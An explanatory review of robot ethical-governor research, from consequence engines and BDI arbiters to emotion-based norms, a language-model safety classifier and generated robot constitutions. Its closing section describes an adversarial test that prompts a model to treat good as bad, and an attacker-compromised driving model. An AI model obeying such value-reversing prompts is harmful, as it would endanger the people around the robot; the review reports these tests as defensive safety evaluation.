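The robot mediator settles conflicts between its rules by a fixed order of priority, with safety first. Such an order ignores degree, so a slight safety risk always outranks a serious intrusion. Researchers at Bristol, Liverpool and Manchester have looked for governors that can weigh one ethical concern against another. They started with robots that evaluated only physical danger.

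### How can a robot predict harm?

A consequence engine is a simulator inside the robot that predicts the results of its possible actions before it chooses one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, explain theirs with a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The person is about to walk into it. The engine simulates each action and gives it two danger scores, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

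| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for her than a fall.

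Under this rule, the robot ignores its own safety whenever its choice affects the person's safety at all. It would drive into the hole to reduce her danger from 1 to 0. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but less so for one that other people also depend on.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. A second e-puck, which had no engine, played the person, and the hole was a virtual square 60 cm across that only the first robot could detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead. A formula then scored each action. One term drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards anyone in danger.

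On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "human", played by another robot, headed for the hole, the first robot got in its way in every run, and the "human" turned aside. In the last trial, two "humans" approached the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued both in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs.

When the engine gave the robot no reason to prefer either "human", the robot tried to reach both and failed to reach either. It succeeded when small differences in starting position or timing made one appear to be in danger first. The engine also starts its evaluation over every half second. This corrects its errors as the robot gets closer, but it probably made the indecision worse, because the robot never commits to a rescue.

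Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two "humans", but they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. They are right that the choice is an ethical one, but leaving the rule out is also a choice, and it led the robot to rescue neither "human" in 14 runs. Tossing a coin and sticking with the result would have treated them equally and, judging by the trial with one "human", would have saved one of them nearly every time.

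In the trials, a robot made these predictions fast enough to act on them, but it relied on an overhead tracking system to locate the robots and a laptop to run the simulator, so the trials do not show that it could do this unaided. The rescues also depended on the other robot's reflex to avoid obstacles, and a distracted person might not swerve.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAO humanoid robots in four experiments, again with a robot as the "human". Their engine combines the predicted outcomes for the robot and the human into a single number, and they point out that the way it combines them determines which ethical rules the robot follows. A reader could easily miss these rules because they are inside a formula. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot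 Behaviour*, made the rules of the e-puck's engine easier to check by replacing its numbers with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and who suffers it.

### Why is simulation not enough?

Winfield argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that starting with consequences is practical because a simulator can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues. Arkin's constraints suggest that simple duties are easy enough to program, although it is difficult to recognise when they apply.

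Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation works well for safety but not for every ethical concern. A simulator can predict that a woman will walk into a hole, but not whether following her around all day to prevent this would violate her autonomy. Privacy is difficult for a similar reason. They write that simulating how information spreads might be enough on social media but probably not among a few relatives and health workers. A robot can easily predict who will know if it tells a man's daughter that he has missed his tablets, but whether this wrongs him depends on what he has agreed to, which the robot has to find out in some other way.

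They also doubt that programming a robot to maximise human well-being would avoid the problem, because well-being is hard to write as a function. Designers have to break it down into features such as safety and privacy and then decide how to balance them.

Their solution is to give each feature its own evidential reasoner, which can use whatever method suits it. The safety reasoner might run a simulation, while the privacy reasoner checks a list of what the residents have agreed to. The robot's ordinary control system sends its options to an arbiter, the reasoners assess them, and the arbiter compares the assessments and sends back its decision. A diagram in Dennis's 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* shows four reasoners, for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. Arkin's governor also gathers evidence before it decides, but it uses a single evidence generator.

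This arrangement lets engineers improve or check one part without altering the others. For example, a faster simulator would require no change to the arbiter. But Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the architecture solves none of the difficulties they describe. In particular, it leaves open how the arbiter should balance a risk of injury against an intrusion.

### What is a BDI agent?

The researchers built the reasoners and the arbiter as BDI agents, programs that make decisions using beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

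The programmer gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A care robot might have a plan whose trigger is the goal of delivering a tablet, whose condition is the belief that the resident is awake, and whose steps are to enter the room and hand the tablet over. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, looks for a plan whose trigger and condition both match, and carries out the steps.

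Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, favour this style because people can follow it. If the robot wakes a resident, the record will show that it entered because it believed she was awake. Such an explanation is often hard to extract from a formula that adds up scores and, in their view, virtually impossible to extract from a neural network. They combined BDI reasoning with a simulator and added a planner that can suggest actions of its own when inaction would lead to harm.

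Cardoso, Ene and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem*, produced an initial version of the governor with several reasoners. One reasoner simulated physical outcomes and made recommendations about safety, while the other used its own past history to make recommendations about autonomy. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, turned this into a general framework, written in a BDI programming language called Jason. It has three types of agent, which communicate as follows:

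1. When the system starts, every agent broadcasts its name, so that the arbiter knows how many reasoners there are.
2. The execution agent, which carries out the actions, asks all the reasoners what to do.
3. Each reasoner chooses one action and sends it to the arbiter with a recommendation, such as a score.
4. The arbiter counts the messages and waits until every reasoner has replied.
5. It selects an action and sends it to the execution agent.

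The developer decides which actions need this procedure, and the robot carries out all others without it. The fourth step, as published, has no time limit, so if one reasoner crashed, the arbiter would presumably wait forever and the robot would receive no instruction. That would be fairly harmless in a weapon that must not fire without permission, but a robot that should be warning someone about radiation would stay silent.

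### How does the arbiter choose?

The first case study simulates an inspection site as a grid. A person walks from one goal to the next, and the robot has to keep the person out of cells with low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) radiation.

When the person is close to radiation, the safety reasoner recommends that the robot give a warning if it is near enough to help, or approach if it is too far away. The autonomy reasoner recommends keeping away, especially if the person is "annoyed". It treats the person as annoyed when a count of recent closeness goes above 3. The count rises with each step the robot spends in the person's cell or a neighbouring one, and falls when they are apart.

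Suppose the robot has just left the person's side, so that the count is still 5, and the person walks up to a red cell. The safety reasoner recommends approaching, with a score of 3. The autonomy reasoner recommends staying put, also with a score of 3. The arbiter multiplies each score by a weight for that reasoner, which the developers set at 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy:

- approach: 3 × 1.2 = 3.6
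- stay put: 3 × 1 = 3

The robot therefore approaches. With equal weights there would be a tie. The published procedure replaces the best action so far only if the next one has a higher score, so it seems the robot would follow whichever reasoner the arbiter happened to consider first.

If the safety scores are whole numbers, like the autonomy reasoner's scores of 1, 2 and 3, a safety weight of 1.2 only breaks ties. A safety score of 2 becomes 2.4, which is still less than an autonomy score of 3. Any weight between 1 and 1.5 would lead to the same decisions.

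Cardoso and colleagues describe this arbiter as utilitarian, but it leaves out a step that most utilitarians would consider essential. It never adds up the effects of an action on safety and autonomy together, because each reasoner scores only the action it recommends. In Dennis and Fisher's original proposal, the reasoners assessed the options that the robot already had. This difference could matter a great deal. Suppose the robot could also call out from where it is, and each reasoner scored all three actions (these scores are illustrative):

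| Action | Safety score × 1.2 | Autonomy score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Call out from a distance | 2.4 | 2 | 4.4 |

Calling out is the best compromise, but neither reasoner would recommend it, so the published arbiter would never evaluate it. Having every reasoner score every action would fix this, but it would require more computation, and someone would have to choose many more scores.

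### What happened when the weights changed?

Cardoso and colleagues tested several pairs of weights, running the inspection simulation for 200 steps with each. In each step, the robot acted first and then the person could move. They counted the warnings and the person's steps onto each colour of cell, and measured the longest unbroken period of annoyance.

Giving autonomy more weight considerably increased exposure to radiation, particularly in the red cells when the autonomy reasoner had full control. More weight on safety did not reduce exposure, but it increased annoyance because the robot followed the person more often. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the warnings already had high scores, so extra weight did not produce more of them. The extra weight presumably tipped less urgent decisions towards safety, such as whether to stay close to someone near a yellow cell.

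This result lets a developer rule out some weights without deciding how much autonomy is worth. If two settings lead to the same exposure, the one that causes less annoyance is better. A developer who assumed that more weight on safety must make people safer would have made the robot more annoying for no benefit.

The results are only suggestive, however, because there seems to have been just one run for each pair of weights. A different route through the grid might have changed the counts. The person was simulated by a program that avoided radiation where possible after a warning, and annoyance was measured only by the robot's own count. Real inspectors might ignore a robot that warned them too often, in which case giving safety more weight could increase their exposure.

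The second reasoner also may not measure autonomy. A person's autonomy concerns her ability to make her own decisions, and a warning about radiation she cannot see helps her do so. The count measures how long the robot has been close to her, which is nearer to personal space. An inspector might have welcomed the robot's company or resented it from the first step, and the robot could find out by asking her.

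### What should a house do about a teenager's smoking?

In the second case study, a smart home's air conditioning detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's bedroom. This time the reasoners use "yes", "no" and "maybe" instead of scores. Each has one action that it can recommend:

- **Legal** can recommend warning the authorities. It answers yes if smoking is illegal for minors, this is not the first time and the parents are out, and no if smoking is legal.
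- **Privacy** can recommend warning the teenager. It answers yes if this is the first time, and no if it has happened before and the parents are at home.
- **Safety** can recommend warning the parents. It answers yes if they are at home, and no if they are out and smoking is legal for minors.
- **Reliability** can recommend recording the event in a log. It answers yes if the log is switched on and there is enough smoke, and no if the log is off.

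Otherwise, the answer is maybe. The arbiter forwards every action that has a yes. If no action has a yes, it chooses the maybe from the highest-ranked reasoner, with safety ranked first, followed by legal, privacy and reliability. If every answer is no, the house does nothing.

Cardoso and colleagues ran the example without giving the house any facts about the law, the parents or earlier incidents. The second column below shows what the rules imply for that run. The third column shows a case they did not report, in which smoking is illegal for minors, the teenager has done it before, the parents are out and the smoke is thick.

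| Reasoner and action | No facts supplied | Repeat incident, parents out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: warn the parents | No | Maybe |
| Legal: warn the authorities | No | Yes |
| Privacy: warn the teenager | Yes | Maybe |
| Reliability: log the event | Maybe | Yes |

In the published run, the house warns the teenager, which seems a sensible response to a first cigarette, but it chooses this response partly because it lacks information. The program treats anything it has no information about as false, so it concludes that smoking is legal for minors and that the parents are out. Arkin's governor probably has the same weakness. Returning "maybe" when a fact is unknown would be safer than returning "no".

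In the second case, the arbiter sends two actions to the house, which carries out the first on the list. The reasoners' ranks apply only to maybes, so the order of the list probably depends on the order in which the messages arrived. That order, rather than any ethical consideration, might determine whether the house reports the teenager to the authorities or merely makes a note.

The privacy reasoner also cannot block the call to the police. It can only reject its own suggestion, which is to warn the teenager. Cardoso and colleagues say that this arbiter resembles a classical ethical governor because it vetoes recommendations. But Arkin's prohibitions could stop an attack whatever the reason for it, whereas here no reasoner can veto an action that another recommends. To keep the house from ever calling the police about a cigarette, a parent would have to rewrite the legal reasoner.

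### Where could an adaptor attach?

This governor has no moral emotion and no learning layer. The scores, weights and ranks stay as the developers set them, however badly a decision turns out. The nearest thing to an adaptive layer is the count of recent closeness used for "annoyed", since it depends on past events and affects what the robot does next. Unlike Arkin's guilt variable, this count can fall as well as rise. It records only where the robot has been, not whether its decisions caused harm.

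The chapter proposes no adaptor, but the obvious place for one would be the arbiter's weights. If the robot stayed put and the person then walked into a red cell, the adaptor could increase the weight on safety. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 would make no difference, for the reason given above. At 1.6, a safety score of 2 would become 3.2 and exceed an autonomy score of 3, so the robot would also intervene in less urgent situations, which the simulations suggest would mostly annoy people.

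Adjusting the safety reasoner itself would probably be better. If people kept reaching red cells before the robot could warn them, the adaptor could make the reasoner treat them as in danger from further away. The adaptor would need the reasoner's prediction, but at present the reasoner sends only its type, an action and a score or answer. Cardoso and colleagues plan to let reasoners also send the beliefs behind a recommendation, which would help.

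Arkin's rule that the variable must never fall during a mission would not suit this robot. His aircraft could always become more cautious by not firing. The inspection robot has no option that is always cautious, because it can do harm both by staying away from people and by staying too close. If its adaptor responded only to radiation, the robot would end up following everyone wherever they went.

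### Can one compare a safety score with an autonomy score?

Comparing 3.6 with 3 makes sense only if a point of safety is worth as much as a point of autonomy before the weights apply, and nothing in the framework ensures this. The programmer of the safety reasoner could have scored danger out of 30 instead of 3 while ranking the dangers in the same order, and safety would then have won every dispute.

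With weights w and scores u, the robot follows the safety reasoner when

w_safety × u_safety > w_autonomy × u_autonomy

Multiplying every safety score by ten has the same effect as multiplying the safety weight by ten. A statement such as "safety counts for 20% more" therefore has no definite ethical meaning unless safety and the value it is compared with are scored in the same unit.

Arguably, the scores need no meaning as long as the robot behaves well. Developers can try different weights in a simulation and choose those whose results they prefer, as Cardoso and colleagues suggest. They still have to compare safety with autonomy, but in much more concrete terms. An inspector may have no opinion about a weight of 1.2, but she can probably say whether she would put up with a robot at her side for ten minutes to avoid one minute in a red cell.

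This seems to be the best use of the framework. Dennis suggests that, in theory, the people affected could approve the rules or utilities that a robot uses. They could judge these better if they saw the results as well as the numbers. But weights that work at one site may not work at another, such as one with narrower corridors, where the robot can hardly avoid being close to people. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address this more general problem with a reasoning cycle that takes in information about the context.

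Other designs avoid a common scale. Dennis describes a system that ranks ethical concerns, such as putting killing above stealing and stealing above lying. To compare two plans, it ignores the concerns that both violate and rejects the plan whose worst remaining violation is more serious. In her example, an unmanned aircraft turns left, damaging itself and airport equipment, because turning right would risk hitting people and continuing would risk hitting a manned aircraft. Bremner and colleagues also rank outcomes without adding them up, by comparing how close the human is to danger, how close the robot is to its objective and how close the robot is to danger.

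Ranking concerns avoids having to decide how much of one equals how much of another, but it has the same problem as the mediator's fixed order. If hitting a person ranks above destroying property, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person outweighs the certainty of destroying property, unless someone defines the concern to exclude tiny risks. Dennis lists how to treat risk and uncertainty among the questions still to explore.

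A more flexible method appears in Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*. Their agents describe each option by its "valuings", which are properties such as "fast", "sustainable" or "high cost", and the programmer states which valuings the agent prefers. For example, an agent deciding whether to buy a train ticket compares the price and the public good with a possible fine and the loss of its reputation. It never converts them into a single number. (It may also decide to break the norm and travel without a ticket, which Arkin's governor would not allow for an ethical prohibition.)

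The difficulty is that someone might have to state many preferences. Suppose a robot considers only danger and intrusion, each of which can be low, medium or high. There are nine combinations and 36 ways to pair them. In 27 of those pairs, one combination is at least as good as the other in both respects, so only nine pairs need a judgement. With four concerns, as in Dennis's diagram, there are 81 combinations and 2,025 pairs that need a judgement. Many of these judgements would follow from others, but the number helps explain why designers prefer to choose four weights.

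A reasonable compromise would be to use weights for most decisions and fixed norms for the few where no trade-off is acceptable. On the inspection site, an obligation could require the robot to warn anyone who is about to enter a red cell, however annoyed that person is. The weights would then determine only how closely the robot follows the person the rest of the time.

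## What other designs join fixed norms to behaviour that adapts?

Designs of this kind differ in what they restrict, what signal makes them adapt, what changes as a result, and whether the norms themselves can change. In Arkin's pair, the governor restricts lethal actions, the robot loses weapons after causing unexpected harm, and the norms stay fixed until people review them. Other researchers have tried different emotional signals, put filters over components that learned their behaviour from data, or let software revise the rules.

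### What is mechanical guilt?

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter between a robot's controller and its actuators. It sits where Arkin's governor does, but it adjusts an action instead of blocking it. Each norm has a function φ, which is zero or more when an action satisfies the norm and negative when the action violates it. The deviation Ψ adds up the violations at one moment, with a weight α for the importance of each norm:

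Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

If the controller proposes an action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + ηΨ

The first term keeps u close to the proposal. The second penalises violations, and η sets how heavily.

Mechanical guilt is the total deviation over a whole trajectory, from step 0 to step T:

G = Ψ₀ + γΨ₁ + γ²Ψ₂ + … + γᵀΨ_T

The discount γ is at most 1. Suppose a hospital robot may not exceed 0.5 metres per second near patients, so that φ = 0.5 − u. With α = 1, η = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 (illustrative values), four steps past a bed might go like this:

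| Step | Proposed speed | Speed after the filter | Deviation | Added to guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.219 |

The guilt comes to 0.46, compared with 0.86 if the robot had moved at the proposed speeds. But the robot still breaks the limit twice, because with these settings the filter never reduces the speed by more than 0.2 metres per second. A higher η would fix this example, but some faster proposal would still exceed the limit. A prohibition like Arkin's is safer for a norm that nobody should trade off.

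Mechanical guilt also counts violations the robot predicted, whereas Arkin's guilt variable mostly counts harm beyond the prediction. Past guilt does not make the robot more careful, because the filter uses only the deviation of the currently proposed action. It would correct the same proposal in the same way after an hour of violations as it would at the start. Batzorig and colleagues also describe a version that plans ahead by weighing expected task reward against expected future deviation, but it does not use past guilt either. The running total is mainly for human overseers, who can respond by changing the norms or the strength of the penalty.

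The discount makes this figure less useful. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 adds about 0.5% of what the same violation would have added at step 0, so overseers would barely notice if the robot got worse. Setting γ to 1 avoids this problem. The long-term goal of Batzorig and colleagues is for expected guilt to approach zero, but the total can never fall, so it can approach zero only if the robot never commits a violation. An average per step would probably express what they mean.

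They tested the filter in a simulation, without physical robots. Four agents drove to random goals in a shared space, and a norm required them to stay 0.15 units apart. These are the results over 200 episodes:

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Norms for pairs added | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
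| Norm against deadlock added | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The second row supports their argument that agents can each keep their own norms and still endanger one another. The improvement in the third row is less surprising, since the filter penalised what the researchers counted, and the unfiltered agents did not try to avoid each other. Ordinary collision-avoidance software would have been a stronger baseline. Batzorig and colleagues list comparisons with ethical governors and other safety filters as future work.

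### Can emotions make agents follow a norm?

The signal comes from the designers' own functions in the mechanical conscience, but partly from bystanders in *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021). Its simulation has 400 agents that need food from a shop that serves eight customers at a time. The norm is to queue. An agent that jumps the queue gets food sooner but delays the others, and an agent whose health reaches zero dies.

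Agents that see another agent jump the queue express a negative emotion, and the offender then registers something like shame or guilt. Each emotion is a number that fades within two steps. When a Noe agent compares its options, it multiplies each action's expected result by a factor that depends on the emotions around it, so it rates jumping the queue as worse when the other agents are angry.

Tzeng and colleagues compared this society with three others. Obedient agents always queue. Anarchic agents jump the queue when they cannot get food. Sanctioning agents reward and punish one another directly, without emotions, and learn from experience. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps:

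| Society | Norm satisfied | Deaths | Average health | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.27 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.50 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.26 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.00 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents settled into queueing after about 100 steps, and the sanctioning agents after about 1,500. Before then, many sanctioning agents that had already learned to queue starved behind those that had not. The high average health in the sanctioning society reflects the survivors, which had fewer competitors.

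Tzeng and colleagues conclude that emotions and sanctions together enforce norms better than sanctions alone. The experiment does not fully support this, because the two societies also differ in foresight. Noe agents estimate the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm, including death, while sanctioning agents do not. Foresight alone could explain much of the difference in deaths. Testing a society with foresight but no emotions would have separated the effects of the two.

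The obedient society did almost as well as Noe, with 1.3 more deaths and the same waiting time. So if one manufacturer built every agent, a fixed rule against jumping the queue would be simpler and work nearly as well. Emotional sanctions seem more useful where nobody can program everyone, as in a real shop where people queue alongside robots from several makers. But those robots would have to recognise people's emotions, which the simulation assumed agents could do perfectly.

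*A Computational Model for Simulation of Moral Behavior* (Eliott and Ribeiro, 2014) relies on empathy instead of disapproval. Its model, MultiA, turns what an agent senses into emotions and into variables that represent its internal needs, and the agent's reinforcement learning uses both. The agent also emulates the internal states of other agents, which Eliott and Ribeiro expect to produce an artificial emotion of sympathy that makes it cooperate selectively. For example, a robot that shares a charger could learn to leave it for a neighbour if it registered the neighbour's low battery as a discomfort of its own.

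MultiA is a computational model whose moral behaviour is supposed to emerge from sympathy rather than written norms, so it has an adaptive layer but no norm layer. Selective cooperation may be realistic, but a care robot that practised it might neglect a resident whose needs it emulated badly. A fixed obligation to check on everyone would guard against that.

### Is an emotional signal more than a penalty?

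Emotions may not be needed to discourage harm, since reinforcement learning can do this by subtracting points from the reward when harm occurs.

An emotional signal might have three advantages over such a penalty. It can come from other people, so designers need not foresee every rude or dangerous act as long as bystanders react to it. It can also last, so a robot could be more careful about everything for a while after a mistake, before it has learned exactly what it did wrong. Finally, it can take options away. If a strike earns 100 points and the harm subtracts 57.75, a robot that maximises its score will strike again. Arkin's adaptor would disable the weapon however many points the next strike would earn.

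The obvious reply is that these signals are penalties under another name. In Noe, this is literally true. The payoffs are −500 for dying, +1 for compliance with a positive emotion, and −1 for a violation with a negative one. The planning version of the mechanical conscience maximises

expected task reward − β × expected guilt

which has the form of an ordinary reward with a penalty of strength β.

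The reply also applies to Arkin's cutoff. If the robot's description of its situation includes the running total of harm, the rule "do not fire once the total exceeds 100" has the same effect as an enormous penalty for firing whenever the total exceeds 100. An engineer can write memory and lost options into a reward in this way, and bystanders' reactions too if the robot can detect them.

The reply seems right about the mathematics, but where the signal is placed still matters in practice. A robot learns from a penalty over many trials, while a separate counter can stop it after a single bad outcome. Operators can also read a counter, set its limit and test it without retraining the robot. These are good reasons to use a separate adaptor, regardless of what its counter is called.

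Describing part of a robot's design as an "emotion" is useful only if psychology suggests behaviour that an engineer would otherwise have missed. People who feel guilty often want to make amends, so a robot modelled on guilt might stay and call for help after knocking someone over. An ordinary penalty would not make it do this. Noe and the mechanical conscience have nothing like this. Noe distinguishes only positive from negative feelings, although Tzeng and colleagues plan to add distinct emotions.

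A direct test would compare agents given an emotional signal with agents given a plain penalty of the same size, duration and source, with equal foresight in both groups. If both groups behaved alike, designers could drop the emotional vocabulary. Neither Tzeng and colleagues nor Batzorig and colleagues ran this comparison.

### Can a language model serve as the governor?

Arkin's governor needs someone to write each prohibition as a logical condition. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, train a small language model to recognise unethical tasks instead. The model learned from the ETHICS dataset, which contains short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the robot arm's next task and gives a probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor turns this into a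 risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − the higher of p and 1 − p) + 0.2 × Var

Var is the variance of the two probabilities. It is largest when the model's output is certain, whereas the second term is largest when the output is uncertain. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of carrying out the task.

The formula makes the same decisions as a simple cutoff on p, although it looks more cautious. With two categories, R rises steadily from 0.1 when p is 0 to 0.7 when p is 1 (using the sample variance). A threshold of 0.4 on R therefore blocks exactly the tasks with p of at least 0.5. The extra terms move the cutoff on p, but they never make the governor block an uncertain task while allowing one with a higher p.

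On descriptions held back from training, the classifier did as follows:

| | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The governor classified 73% of descriptions correctly, compared with the 54% it would have got right by calling everything acceptable. It missed a third of the unsafe descriptions. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the design as a conservative safety filter, but it missed unsafe descriptions more often than it wrongly stopped acceptable ones, and a conservative filter should do the opposite. During training, its error rose on new examples while falling on the training examples, which suggests that it was memorising them. The robot tasks were also simulated descriptions, with no physical arm, and the design wasn't compared with any other governor.

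The design also loses much of what made the original governor easy to check. Its symbolic part is essentially the comparison of a score with a threshold. If the arm won't pass someone a kitchen knife, an operator can see the score but not the norm behind it. The design also doesn't adapt after training, even if the arm hurts someone.

### Can a governor take on new norms?

Another design keeps the rules explicit and lets only the robot's task behaviour adapt. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Neufeld and colleagues placed normative supervisors, which hold written rules, over reinforcement learning agents. The agent adapts in response to its ordinary reward, while the rules stay as people wrote them.

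Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, accept that people can read and verify such rules. They object that somebody has to write a fixed set in advance that captures the full moral complexity of the setting. This objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant and weaker for a robot arm in a fenced cell. Learning can also make gaps in the rules more dangerous. If a rule forbids touching people and the reward favours speed, the agent may learn to pass within a centimetre of them.

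GRACE, a design that can add rules, has three parts. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module pursues the task within those limits, and a guard checks each specific action before the system carries it out. A moral adviser, who could be a user, an expert or a committee, corrects the system by telling it what it should have done and why.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot therapist:

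1. The moral module starts with two rules. One is to protect sensitive data, and the other is to follow the patient's stated wishes, which takes priority.
2. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the module allows the chatbot only to protect it, and the chatbot does nothing.
3. The adviser says that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a rule and ranks it above data protection.
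4. The patient now sends the same message and asks the chatbot not to intervene. No ranking settles whether reporting harm outweighs his wish, so the module permits both, and the decision-making module chooses.
5. If it chooses to call for help, the guard checks the number and can reject the call if it is not an emergency number.

The adviser's correction contains far more information than Arkin's guilt total, because it includes the relevant fact and the action the adviser expected. The moral module can also compare the correction with what it had permitted. The comparison shows whether its rules were wrong or the other two modules allowed something it had forbidden.

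The fourth step is a weakness because the decision-making module, which the architecture is supposed to constrain, decides whether to report a suicidal patient. Jahn and colleagues point out that the module can estimate how great the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. Those estimates are useful, but the chatbot could pass them to a person on duty and report the risk by default if nobody answered. The example also shows that one correction may not be enough, since the adviser ranked the new rule above data protection only, and the patient's next message required a comparison the adviser had not made.

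Two related works apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a "moral shield" that restricts an agent to actions supported by the reasons it recognises, with corrections from a "moral judge". In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent on a bridge has a reason not to push people off and a reason to hurry to someone in the water. If the agent has no ranking of these reasons, it picks one at random until the judge tells it which matters more. Its reasoning will then match that feedback in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. This guarantee depends on the agent's list of those facts. If the list omits the water's depth, the agent will treat a paddling child and a drowning one alike.

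GRACE has not been fully evaluated. Jahn and colleagues present the architecture and the worked example, and mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the system down and whether it can use advice from real overseers.

### Can a robot's rules come from data?

GRACE needs an adviser to notice each mistake. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind look for mistakes before the robot makes them. They generated robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-English rules placed at the start of an AI model's prompt.

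To produce the rules, the researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous addition to each, such as a chainsaw on a table, and a second model edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. The researchers merged thousands of these rules into constitutions of various lengths.

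They also had a language model amend the rules. The model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

This process can change a rule before anyone is harmed, which is a great advantage over an adaptor that waits for harm. But it can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. "Minimise harm" permits surgery, but it might also permit injuring one person to spare two others. Given the earlier arguments about rewriting norms, loosening a rule probably needs more scrutiny than adding a prohibition. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use.

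They tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The questions draw on the edited pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. In one question, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and is about to leave without putting up a warning sign. The score is the share of answers that agree with people's judgements. In a second, hostile test, they prompted the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution.

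| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rule, 1 round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, 5 rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
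| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main result is the 84.3% in the last row, but most of its lead over the model with no constitution comes from the hostile test. That baseline is weak, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because a model with no constitution has no written rules to counter a prompt that reverses its values. In the normal test, the lead is only 4.1 percentage points, and the much shorter "good person" rule does slightly better. The winning constitution also came from a comparison of 339, so part of its lead may be luck.

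Amendment raised the average score of the generated rules considerably but lowered that of Asimov's laws, so amending a constitution automatically without testing the result seems unwise. Length is also a problem, because few people could carefully review 300,000 characters. This weakens the main argument for writing the rules in English.

The researchers also used a constitution to check commands from a driving model that an attacker had compromised. Some constitutions led to the right answer in all seven situations. A second model with no constitution also got all seven right once its prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. These results are stronger evidence for having an independent check than for any particular set of rules.

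No physical robot carried out or refused an action in these tests. The closest test was a live video call, in which the model allowed a user to cut a banana with a knife but objected to cutting a hand. On another occasion it forbade cutting the banana on the grounds that the fruit was fragile. Sermanet and colleagues sketched, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reached the robot's body, much as a governor does.

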